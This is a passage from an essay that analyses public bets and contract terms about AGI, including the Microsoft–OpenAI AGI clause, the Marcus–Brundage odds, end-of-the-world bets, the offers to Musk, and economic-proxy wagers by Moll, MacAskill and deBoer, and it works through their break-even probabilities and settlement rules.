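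The moderators could also have cancelled the markets and returned everyone's stakes. One trader strongly opposed this because people would lose profits they had made over several years. Cancellation is less objectionable if traders know from the start that it could happen. *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* states that an ambiguous outcome may be decided by a consensus of moderators or end in no result.

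In November 2025 the moderators still hadn't chosen a definition of AGI. This hardly mattered for the market with a deadline at the end of that year, where the probability of AGI was 1.1%. But RemNi's series runs until 2048, and a later deadline makes it more likely that some system will satisfy one definition and not another.

### Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI spent almost seven years trying to settle in a commercial contract how to decide when AGI has arrived. They apparently gave up, even though both had lawyers and a great deal to lose.

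*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Willison (2026), collects the clause's wording from OpenAI's own statements. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights would end at AGI, so the companies needed something more precise than the economic definition in OpenAI's charter.

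According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. This figure comes from press reports, not the companies' public statements. A numerical threshold is appealing, but the test concerns a system's *ability* to generate profits, so someone has to forecast them before the money arrives. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried it might do so prematurely.

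On 28 October 2025, the companies added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel's verification (Microsoft, 2025). However, the decision mattered less than before, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would now run through 2032 even if AGI arrived.

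The panel could not act until OpenAI declared AGI. This was a reasonable restraint on OpenAI, which stood to save money by announcing AGI early, though it gave Microsoft a reason to hope for strict judges. Outsiders could not assess the arrangement any further. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complained that the companies had given no clear definition of AGI, no criteria and no names. According to Willison, the two companies said jointly in February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

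Two months later the companies replaced the test with dates. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Neither list of terms mentions AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took this to mean that the clause was no longer in force. That is the natural reading, although the companies did not say so explicitly. No ruling by the panel, or list of its members, has turned up.

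The end of the clause doesn't prove that AGI is impossible to judge, because OpenAI also wanted to sell its products through other cloud companies, which the new agreement allowed. The clause was gone by September, when Brockman claimed that AGI had arrived. His claim was only a personal opinion, but under the earlier terms a formal declaration by OpenAI would have sent the question to the panel, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have depended on the answer.

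### Fixed rules and discretion

Kurzweil and Kapor wrote their rules in 2002, when a machine that could pass for human over two hours seemed almost certain to be intelligent. Bergen now thinks the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The rules may therefore give a clear result in 2029 that is weaker evidence of intelligence than either man expected. Kumar could disregard a test that had lost its meaning, since his instructions allow him to revise the requirements as people learn more about intelligence.

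The disadvantage of this freedom is that Kokotajlo and Self-Embedded Agent are also betting on his judgement. Suppose a bettor thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI will exist by the deadline, and that the arbiter will get the answer right 90% of the time either way. The chance of a ruling that AGI exists is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%, and most of that is the chance of a mistaken ruling. An unreliable arbiter therefore helps whichever side is less likely to be right. Fixed rules reduce this kind of error if they measure what the bettors care about.

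Giving judges some discretion seems worthwhile in AGI bets, despite the drawbacks. Nobody in 2002 could have listed what an AI system would be good and bad at in 2026, and probably nobody can do so now for 2030. But bettors can leave the meaning of AGI to a judge and still fix everything else: who judges, who replaces a judge, how many votes decide, when the verdict is due, and what happens to the money if there is no verdict. Kurzweil and Kapor settled most of these terms. Marcus and Brundage settled very few, but they still have about a year before the deadline to choose their judges.

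## What the odds and stakes reveal

Marcus and Brundage left much of the judging open, but they fixed the sums. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he breaks even if AI has a 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%, chance of managing eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he cares only about the expected money, he must think the chance is at least that high. Marcus takes the other side, so he breaks even if there is about a 9% chance that AI falls short.

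### Ten to one

Brundage took a bold position in the bet. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave him a 17% chance of winning, which implies an average loss of about $16,000. Someone who agreed with them should have put up only about $410 against Marcus's $2,000.

Marcus's side of the bet shows very little about how likely he thinks AI is to succeed. Someone who was 90% sure that AI would succeed would be far more optimistic than those forecasters, but would still expect to gain $200 on average by taking the same side.

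Marcus and Brundage added a note to their post explaining that Marcus's 10:1 odds came from Brundage's strong confidence, not from a lack of confidence on Marcus's part. They advised readers "not to infer Gary's beliefs from the odds". Bookmakers offer 10:1 on horses they expect to lose, so a reader might otherwise suppose that Marcus thought AI would probably succeed. One indication of what he did believe is his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he was prepared for the number to be zero.

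Even Brundage's 91% holds only if he was betting just for the expected money. Long odds also attract attention and make the person offering them look sure of himself. If that was worth $5,000 to him whoever won, he would break even when 2,000*p* + 5,000 = 20,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 68%, still a confident forecast but a much less surprising one.

### The pledge to donate anyway

Both men also promised to donate their own stakes whatever the result, $20,000 from Brundage and $2,000 from Marcus. The winner chooses which charities receive the combined $22,000.

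Whether the odds still indicate what Brundage believed depends on what he would otherwise have done with the money. If he had planned to give $20,000 to his favourite charity anyway, winning brings that charity an extra $2,000 and losing costs it $20,000, so his break-even probability is still 91%. But the amount at stake may be much smaller than it looks. If he thinks a dollar does 90% as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own, he stands to gain the equivalent of $200 or lose the equivalent of $2,000. If he had not planned to donate at all, he is $20,000 poorer whoever wins, so he must have had some other reason to bet, and the odds no longer put any bound on how likely he thought he was to win.

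The two men wrote that they made the bet to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, not to make money. That leaves reputation as the main incentive, since both are known for their judgement about AI and people will remember who won.

The effect on each man's reputation depends on how many tasks AI completes, not only on who wins the money. If AI manages seven tasks, Marcus wins the full $20,000, but many readers would think Brundage had been closer to the truth. If it manages two, Brundage loses the same amount and looks much worse. Reputation is arguably a better incentive than the money, because it rewards each man for being roughly right about AI rather than for landing on the right side of a threshold. It also gives both of them a reason to argue about the count after the judges have decided.

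### Why money is a poor stake

Hanson's worry about betting on a technology that makes everyone rich applies strongly to AGI. Suppose Ana bets Ben $100 at even odds that AGI will arrive by 2030, and both think a dollar will be worth only a tenth as much to them if it does. Ana risks $100 to win what would feel like $10, so she needs to be at least 91% confident that AGI will arrive by then, just as Brundage does at 10:1. Ben's loss would feel like only $10, so he needs to be only at least 9% confident that it won't.

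A sceptic can therefore offer even odds at little cost, and a believer may turn them down because the winnings would be of little use. But if AGI destroyed most people's wages and left property and markets intact, savings might matter more than they do now. A bettor has to guess what AGI would do to the economy as well as when it will arrive.

Bettors who pay their stakes at the start of a long bet tie up the money for years, at the growing cost that Branwen calculated, while those who keep the money until the end have to trust each other to pay.

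Kokotajlo ran into these problems in 2020. He thought there was about a 50% chance that by 2030 the world would pass a "point of no return", after which money would be nearly worthless to him, so he looked for a bet that would win him knowledge and help instead. In the forum post *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (kokotajlod, 2020), he proposed paying someone who expected slower progress. In return, if that person later came round to his view, they would publicly admit that he had been right and give him a platform. He also suggested paying for a two-hour conversation about their reasons. Elsewhere he wondered whether such people would act as if he were right for five years if he acted as if they were right after that.

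Time and attention are useful before the deadline, so these stakes avoid the problem with money. They are harder to enforce, because nobody can hold a public admission in escrow. Kokotajlo wasn't very happy with the ideas himself.

### Paying the pessimist first

Another solution is to pay one side upfront. The economist Garett Jones, writing for the economics website Econlib (2012), called this an "uninsurance" policy. Someone who expects disaster takes money now, keeps it if the disaster comes, and pays back more if it doesn't. Kokotajlo later used the same arrangement in his bet on AGI by 2030.

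The best-known example is a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the worry fanciful. Caplan published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky will pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that humans failed to align with their values has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Because the bet is about extinction rather than AGI, Caplan wins even if AGI arrives in 2028, provided biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface in 2030.

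Yudkowsky keeps the $100 he received if the world ends, and loses $100 overall if it doesn't. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if the chance of doom is 50%.

But interest matters over thirteen years. Money that doubles in that time grows by 5.5% a year, because 1.055¹³ is about 2. Caplan therefore regarded the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%. If Yudkowsky could have earned 5% a year after inflation, the $200 he might owe in 2030 would have been worth about $106 in 2017. He would have gained $100 if the world ended and lost about $6 if it didn't, so a 6% chance of doom would have been enough to justify the bet.

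A later bet had much steeper terms. In 2024 Vasco Grilo, a donor who favours animal welfare charities, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. In return, Greg Colbourn, who supports PauseAI, agreed that he or his heirs would pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation Grilo chooses if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had made a similar but smaller deal with Colbourn.

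| Bet | Paid at the start | Repaid if people survive | Length | Real interest per year | Break-even chance of doom, if money earns 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caplan–Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | About 3.7 years | 21% | 40% |
| Caplan–Colbourn | $250 | $500 | Just under 4 years | At least 19% | About 40% |

All three bets double the money, but Colbourn needed to be far more worried than Yudkowsky to justify his. He seems to have been, since he thought he had roughly an even chance of never having to repay Grilo.

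*Loans are bets on doom* raises a serious objection to reading beliefs from these figures. It points out that paying someone $100 now for $200 in ten years is the same as lending at 7.18% a year. A person who expects the world to end could borrow from a bank instead, because the end of the world would cancel that debt too. If the bank charges 10%, paying Grilo 21% would be foolish, however certain the person is of doom. When someone who can borrow freely accepts a bet like this, it shows only that the bet's interest rate was lower than the bank's.

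Several people told Colbourn that he should have taken out a loan instead. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% and might get more expensive. He also said that a major reason for the bet was to show how serious he was, and he thought €10,000 would do more good at PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 at the end of 2027. Someone with that opinion could accept the bet even with almost no fear of extinction by the deadline, so his acceptance reflects his views about charity as well as his forecast.

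Yudkowsky also had unusual motives for betting. He asked Caplan to mention in the announcement that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets.

Paying in advance also makes trust more important. To be sure of repaying Grilo, Colbourn would have had to set aside about €16,700 at 5% interest on the first day, in order to receive €10,000. A fully secured bet is therefore useless to the pessimist, but without security the optimist depends on the pessimist's honesty. Jones thought this was the real obstacle. He guessed that someone who took $1 now should promise $2 in twelve years with collateral, or perhaps $4 without. Those figures imply interest of about 6% and 12% a year, so about half of the second rate reflects the lack of collateral rather than anyone's belief about the end of the world.

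Grilo calculated that the bet would earn him more than shares, which he assumed would return 5% a year after inflation, if he received at least 60% of the promised sum on average. He expected about 90%. He put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, so for him the bet was mostly about whether Colbourn would pay.

Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 with others, but struggled to find a way to guarantee payment. He had heard that a contract using his house as security probably wouldn't be enforceable. Caplan complained in 2026 that he had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last few years. That is partly because few lenders would allow it, and partly because someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of doom would also expect a 50% chance of having to live with the debt.

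### The offers to Musk

In 2022, Marcus challenged Musk to a $100,000 bet. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur and writer, matched that amount, and other experts raised the total to $500,000 within days. Wadhwa, writing for the business-education company Duke CE, confirmed that the bet was at even money. It was therefore worth taking if Musk thought AI was more likely than not to pass three of the five tasks, and he had sounded more confident than that in his tweet about AGI.

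Wadhwa and Marcus called the sum "chump change" for Musk but real money to them. They said he should either take the bet or admit that his pronouncements were "off-the-cuff hunches". He did neither. The Next Web (2022) called him "the world's richest blusterer", so his silence brought him at least a little bad press.

On 8 April 2024 Musk made a stronger prediction, guessing in a live conversation on X that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". In *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, the journalist Chris Morris (2024) called this an acceleration of Musk's earlier forecast. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it, and moments later Damion Hankejh, an investor, offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus told Musk about the larger offer the next day in another open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior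 AGI*. Musk didn't reply, and neither did his staff when The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

A few days later Marcus wrote, "If I were Elon, I wouldn't take the bet either." He understood Musk to mean that AI would be able to do any intellectual work that any human can do, so he and Hankejh could win by finding one task that the best humans could do and AI couldn't. He listed fourteen candidates, from following a film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and thought there might be thousands or millions more. Even if AI had an independent 90% chance of managing each of the fourteen, it would have only a 23% chance of managing them all. With a hundred tasks at 99% each, the chance would be 37%.

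Musk may instead have used "smarter than any one human" to mean overall ability, just as people call someone the smartest person in a room without expecting her to be the best at everything. Some of Marcus's examples, such as riding a mountain bike along a forest trail, are hardly intellectual work. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter warned that he would need an objective benchmark, because reasonable people might be arguing by the end of 2025 that AGI had arrived.

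*2025 in AI predictions* later rated Musk's claim "mostly false", but added that it was hard to evaluate because AI's abilities are uneven. A bet has to be settled one way or the other. Musk would have lost the $10 million on Marcus's reading of the claim, but on a looser reading the two sides might still disagree about who won.

### Reasons for silence

Musk has bet before, according to the author and podcaster Sam Harris, a former friend whose account Fortune (2025) reported. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, Musk staked $1 million against a $1,000 bottle of tequila that the United States would have fewer than 35,000 cases. Harris suggested raising the number to 3.5 million, which would have made the bet easier for Musk to win, but Musk replied that Harris had lost his mind. When official figures reached 35,000 deaths a few weeks later, Harris texted Musk to ask whether that settled the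 bet, and he says he never got an answer.

At those odds, Musk needed a 99.9% chance of winning to expect to break even. If Harris's story is accurate, Musk either was absurdly confident in his forecast or did not take the $1 million seriously, and the second seems more likely. A billionaire who accepts a bet may therefore not pay if he loses.

In a December 2024 post for Econlib, a month before Harris published his story, the economist Scott Sumner gave other reasons for refusing bets. Small winnings wouldn't change his life, and large losses would upset his wife. Strangers might not pay, and collecting the money would be aggravating. Accepting one bet would also encourage hostile readers to demand more bets, many of them too vague to settle. He made a half-joking exception for large bets with Musk, whose fame would put him under pressure to pay.

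Some of these reasons fit Musk better than others. Risk aversion is a good excuse for an ordinary academic asked to stake $100,000, but not for one of the richest people in the world. His wealth also leaves him almost nothing to gain from winning. The threat of further challenges is a more plausible reason, since anyone who makes as many predictions as Musk could spend all day answering challengers. A commenter on an earlier Econlib post (2013) compared famous people to champion boxers who avoid big fights because they have little to gain and a lot to lose.

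Musk may also have had enough money at stake in AI already. *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes the economics blogger Noah Smith, who argued that the risk of a bet depends on everything else the bettor owns. Musk's companies stand to gain from rapid progress in AI, so a bet on AGI would add to a risk he already carries. A cautious person in his position might firmly expect AGI and still bet against it as insurance. The sums Marcus offered were too small for this to matter much financially, but Musk can point to his companies as a much larger stake than any wager.

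Caplan rejects such excuses. In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* he replied to Smith that if investments really revealed beliefs, people should be able to work out a stranger's beliefs from his portfolio. Musk's shares, for example, suggest that he expects AI to be profitable, but they don't show whether he expects AGI by 2029 or 2039. In another post for Econlib, Caplan argued that people who turn down every bet are secretly aware of their own ignorance.

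That is too strong as a general rule, because Sumner's reasons are good. But a bet at even odds on one's own claim is an easy test, and not taking it is some evidence of doubt. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a sincere believer in the same position would accept. Suppose a reader of the 2022 letter thought there was a 50% chance that Musk didn't believe his prediction, and that he would never accept the bet if he didn't. If a sincere Musk would have accepted half the time, his silence raises the reader's estimate of the chance that he didn't believe it to 67%. If a sincere Musk would have accepted only one time in ten, the estimate rises to just 53%.

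The second figure is probably closer, because hardly anyone expected Musk to reply. When one of Marcus's readers set up a prediction market on the 2024 offer, 93%, including Marcus, thought Musk wouldn't take it. Musk's silence therefore can't be strong evidence of anything. His silence on the 2024 offer is especially weak evidence, since Marcus would have refused that offer in Musk's place.

Musk could also have rejected the five tasks and named his own, as Ehrlich chose his own metals. Other optimists have done this. Victor Taelin, a programmer, said he would bet up to 100k that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and defined it as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marked his forecast false, but he had said what would count as AGI. Musk could have done the same in one tweet without risking any money,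 and the fact that he didn't suggests he had no particular test in mind.

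## Betting on measurable outcomes instead of AGI

Musk never named a test for AGI. Other people have bet on the future of AI without relying on the term. David Chalmers's philosophy paper *Verbal Disputes* (2011), which is about how to tell a real disagreement from an argument about words, helps to explain why that can work.

He began with a story from William James in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel always faces him. The people arguing about this agree on where the man and the squirrel went, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

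In Chalmers's test, which he called the method of elimination, the two sides stop using the disputed word and try to state part of their original disagreement without it. People arguing over whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck. In the argument over Pluto, it is hard to find anything left to disagree about once "planet" is banned. Chalmers made an exception for words so basic that the dispute can't be expressed without them, such as "good" in a language with no other moral terms. The exception doesn't cover "AGI", because people can easily describe what they expect machines to do without using the term.

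The dispute about AGI is probably only partly about what the term means. Huang and Marcus meant different things by it, but they might also disagree about how well current systems cope with unfamiliar situations.

Chalmers also pointed out that arguments about words matter when a contract depends on them. In a Monty Python sketch, a man who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. The dispute is about the meaning of "argument", but that meaning determines whether he got what he paid for. People who bet on "AGI" create the same problem for themselves, and they can avoid it by agreeing not to use the word before they set the stakes.

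### Growth of 15% in a year

On 14 August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll used X to propose a bet about explosive economic growth, and the philosopher William MacAskill suggested terms the same day. By 16 August they had agreed, and three other people had joined. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if real (inflation-adjusted) GDP per person in the United States rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033.

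| Expects explosive growth | Doubts it | Stakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| William MacAskill | Benjamin Moll | $10,000 against $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | Andrew Ho | $25,000 against $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | Andrew Ho | $25,000 against $100,000 |

The odds are 4:1 throughout, so the fast-growth side breaks even at a 20% chance of winning. Each pair settles separately, so Moll's $40,000 wouldn't depend on whether Ho could pay. If MacAskill wins, Moll's money would go to a charity working on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. The other bettors would receive any winnings in cash.

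If output per person grew by 15% a year, it would double in five years, compared with 35 years at 2%. A threshold this high excludes a lot of growth that most people would call revolutionary. MacAskill would lose even if output per person grew by 10% every year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2033, which would make Americans almost twice as rich.

Most of the other clauses deal with ways the wrong side could win on the figures. The rule about the previous peak, which Moll posted on 15 August, compares output per person in each quarter with the highest quarter on record up to a year before. Suppose output per person stands at 100, falls to 85 in a slump, and is back at 100 a year later. If the bettors compared each quarter only with the same quarter a year earlier, this would count as a 17.6% rise, and Moll would owe $40,000 for an ordinary recovery. Under the rule, output would have to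 reach 115 for Moll to lose.

MacAskill posted the clause that only human beings count as people, which protects his side of the bet. If officials ever included AI systems in the population, the same output would be divided among more "people". Suppose output rises by 30% in a year while the number of humans stays the same, but the government starts counting enough AI systems to add 20% to the population. Official output per person would rise by only 8%, and MacAskill would lose even though the boom he bet on was happening. This may never happen, but including the clause has no downside.

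Official growth figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the government agency that produces them, issues three estimates for each quarter and may revise the figures again later. If a release shows a rise of between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors go by the third estimate. If it shows more than that, the fast-growth side wins at once, so an estimate of 16% would settle the bet even if the bureau cut it to 14% the following month. This rule gives the bet a definite end, but it slightly favours the fast-growth side, because an upward revision can still win them the bet before it closes, while a downward revision can't undo a win.

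If the bureau abandons the series, or the result is otherwise in dispute, a neutral arbiter will decide. The bettors haven't chosen one yet. Marcus and Brundage didn't choose one either, but the omission matters much less here because this bet probably won't need an arbiter.

Nobody has put any money in escrow, so the bettors rely on each other's reputations, and Albanie and Cohen must trust Ho for a combined $200,000. Escrow would have removed that risk, but the sceptics would have had to lock up $240,000 for about seven and a half years. If they could otherwise have earned 5% a year after inflation, and the escrow account only kept pace with inflation, they would have given up about $106,000 to win $60,000, which even sceptics certain of winning would have refused.

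Nobody pays until the bet is settled, and the sums rise with consumer prices, so the odds are easier to interpret than those in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, which depended heavily on interest rates. The 20% is still approximate, because of Hanson's old worry that winnings matter less once everyone is richer. If a dollar won during a boom is worth half as much to the fast-growth side as a dollar in normal times, that side needs a 33% chance of winning to break even, and adjusting for inflation doesn't change that.

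### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

Six months earlier, the essayist Freddie deBoer had offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not disrupt the American economy within three years. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped to write AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer complained that commentators kept telling him what AI would do instead of showing him what it was doing.

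DeBoer made the bet about the economy because he rejects terms like "AGI" and "the Singularity", which he says "aren't scientifically defined and let people move the goalposts endlessly" (quoted in *AI and the Economy*, by the economist Arnold Kling). This applies Chalmers's method, and deBoer sensibly banned a near-synonym as well as "AGI" itself.

DeBoer listed 17 conditions in place of the terms, and Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* sets them out in full. He wins only if all of them are true on 14 February 2029.

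| Area | What must be true |
| --- | --- |
| Jobs | Unemployment is at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labour force; no official occupational category has lost half its jobs |
| Output | Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity has not grown by more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years |
| Prices and shares | The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level; inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year |
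| Companies | The median Fortune 500 profit margin is 2–35%; the five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services is down by no more than 35%; employment in five occupations, including law and software, is down by no more than 45% in total; real median pay in computing and mathematics is down by no more than 60%; graduates still earn at least 30% more than people who only finished high school |
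| Inequality | The Gini coefficient is below 0.60; the top 1% receive less than 35% of income; the top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth; median household income has not fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean |

Most of these limits are very loose. Unemployment could reach 17% and shares could lose half their value without deBoer losing the bet. In a comment under Kling's post that is evidently his, deBoer defended the 18% figure by pointing out that unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier (during the pandemic) for reasons unrelated to AI. He said he had found it hard to set limits that some other kind of catastrophe would not break.

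### What it costs to need all seventeen

DeBoer set loose limits, but he loses if any one of the 17 conditions fails, so he could be nearly certain of each and still have a substantial chance of losing. If the conditions were independent and each had a 97% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 0.97¹⁷, or about 60%. At 90% each, it would be about 17%.

The conditions aren't really independent. A severe depression would push up unemployment, cut output and sink the stock market all at once, while in a quiet year almost everything stays within its limits. If each condition's failure rate stays the same, a tendency to fail together makes it more likely that none fails. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a great upheaval in which each condition has a 50% chance of failing, and that otherwise each has only about a 0.5% chance. Each condition still holds 97% of the time overall,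 but all 17 now hold together 87% of the time. With failure rates of 3%, deBoer's chance of winning could be anywhere from 49%, if no two conditions ever fail together, to 97%, if all 17 always fail together.

This effect is weaker where breaking one limit makes breaking another less likely. For example, a boom that pushes productivity above its ceiling makes a collapse in output less likely. Still, traders evidently thought the conditions were linked overall. According to a comment on a separate Manifold market, the single conditions were trading at 87–92%. If they were independent, the full set would have traded at about 17%, but traders priced it at around 60%.

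Kling also gave deBoer about a 60% chance, and he singled out the condition on occupations as rash. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into about two dozen major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, and deBoer didn't specify which he meant by "category". The choice could decide the bet. If each group or occupation independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs by 2029, the chance that at least one would do so is about 2% for the major groups and 55% for the detailed occupations. Traders had already suggested interpreters and translators as a likely candidate.

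On the separate market, this condition traded at 71% at one point. Because all 17 conditions must hold for deBoer to win, anyone who accepted that price would have to give him at most a 71% chance, even if the other 16 were certain. A minimum size for each occupation would have removed most of the problem.

DeBoer specified his data less carefully than Moll and MacAskill, who named the exact series and tied the settlement to its publication. He set limits for inequality without choosing among the competing ways of measuring it. Several of the annual figures for 2028 also won't be available by February 2029. The unemployment rate will be available by then, but the bet needs all 17 answers, so it can't be settled until the last figure is published.

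### Alexander's reply

Alexander did not accept the offer. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, a post in the newsletter Precariat Musings, quotes his answer: "My median for AGI is more like early 2030s". He added that such large economic effects might take a few more years, and made a counter-offer: "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." The newsletter described this as accepting with a longer timeframe, but it was a new challenge, and no evidence has been found that deBoer accepted it.

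TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview deBoer gave that month, reports that he accused AI's promoters of making extravagant claims and then retreating to safer ones when pressed. The criticism fits some of them. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, had just predicted that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months, so he would have little reason to object to a deadline three years away.

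The charge is less fair to Alexander, who wrote in a later post, *My AI Opinions*, that he had always expected slower progress than the AI 2027 scenario. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He also gave a 25% chance that the "diffusion gap", the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs, would be shorter than three years. If the two estimates are independent, there is only about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and spreads that quickly, and even then AI might not do half of those jobs until 2030. Someone with these views has good reason to turn down a bet on 2029.

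The exchange shows what Chalmers's method can find. DeBoer thought he and Alexander disagreed about the next three years. After he replaced "AGI" with economic figures, it turned out that they might both expect a fairly normal economy in February 2029, and that their real disagreement was about the 2030s.

Alexander's counter-offer moves the date to 2036, which makes the bet much easier for him to win if "the same bet" means the same limits. DeBoer loses if output rises by more than 35%. That takes growth of 10.5% a year over three years, which would be astonishing, but only about 3% a year over ten. American output grew by roughly 40% between 1990 and 2000, without AGI. Share prices would have to rise by 12.5% a year instead of 48% to pass their limit, which would be strong but plausible for a decade. DeBoer would be unwise to accept 2036 unless the two men raised the limits to keep the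 bet about AI.

### AGI without growth, and growth without AGI

Chalmers gave a rough test of when one dispute is part of another. Settling the smaller claim either way should lead the two sides to agree on the larger one. The test is also useful for judging a proxy for AGI. Explosive growth does fairly well if it happens. If output per person jumped by 15% in a year and AI companies were plainly responsible, many sceptics would probably concede that AI had become something like AGI. But the absence of such growth would do little to settle the dispute, because AGI could exist for years without producing it.

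Alexander's forecasts show how this could happen. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, but automating more than half of jobs takes until the late 2030s, and GDP does not "go vertical" until around then. If he is exactly right, the fast-growth side loses its bet with Moll and Ho two years after AGI arrives. Alexander thinks regulation is the strongest reason to expect AGI to spread slowly, and he notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. But he also argues that AGI could do much of the work of installing itself, since it could replace the IT department a company would otherwise have to hire.

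Even fast adoption of AI might not meet the condition. Suppose AI raises output by 30% in one year in half of the economy, and the other half, which might include building houses and caring for the elderly, doesn't grow. The whole economy then grows by 15%, which only just meets the condition. If AI transformed a third of the economy instead, output there would have to grow by 45% in a year.

This makes one result of the growth bet much stronger evidence about AGI than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 50% chance of existing by the end of 2033, and that explosive growth has a 30% chance of happening by then if AGI exists and a 1% chance if it doesn't. If the growth happened and MacAskill won, the chance that AGI existed would rise from 50% to 97%. If it didn't and Moll won, the chance would fall only to 41%, and we would learn mostly about the economy.

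The 1% is there because output can also surge for other reasons, and the terms don't require AI to have caused the boom. American GDP grew by 18.9% in 1942, as the country armed for war, more than enough to meet the condition even after adjusting for population growth. A repeat of 1942 is unlikely, though, and the peak rule excludes recoveries from recessions, so false positives should be rare.

DeBoer's list is much more exposed to them. A deep enough recession, a war or another pandemic could break one of his limits, and he would lose $5,000 for reasons unrelated to AI. A trader on Manifold objected that deBoer would also win if the economy stayed just inside his limits, even though it would then be growing at an unprecedented rate, as Alexander might have predicted. Alexander could win because one occupation had shrunk, in an economy that was otherwise as normal as deBoer expected.

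A win for deBoer in 2029 would be good evidence against people who, like Suleyman, expected AI to take over office work almost immediately, but very weak evidence about what AI can do. DeBoer himself told TBPN that the internet and the smartphone reshaped society, yet productivity and GDP are growing at nearly the same rate as in the mid-1990s. If a technology can change so much and barely affect those figures, steady figures can't show that a technology is unimpressive. Productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, but that is only a third of the annual rate at which he would lose the bet.

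How much readers could learn from a loss for deBoer would depend on which conditions failed. If employment and output fell together, the likely cause would be an ordinary recession. If white-collar employment fell by half while productivity rose sharply, AI would be the first cause to suspect. He would lose the bet if any single condition failed, so readers would have to look at the figures themselves to tell these cases apart.

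Marcus and Brundage tried to avoid the problem of slow adoption by betting on what is technically feasible, whether or not anybody uses it. This is closer to the question of AGI, but it also means they need judges, whereas Moll and MacAskill probably don't. Brundage could win his bet on what AI can do by the end of 2027, and MacAskill could still lose his bet on AI's effect on the economy six years later.

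## Whether wagers have clarified or distorted AI forecasts

Most of the wagers described so far are still open, so nobody knows how the losers will respond. A few smaller bets on AI, about pictures, exams and mathematics problems, have ended or nearly ended. None of them could have settled whether AGI exists, but they are the best available evidence of what people learn from betting on AI.

### The raven with the key

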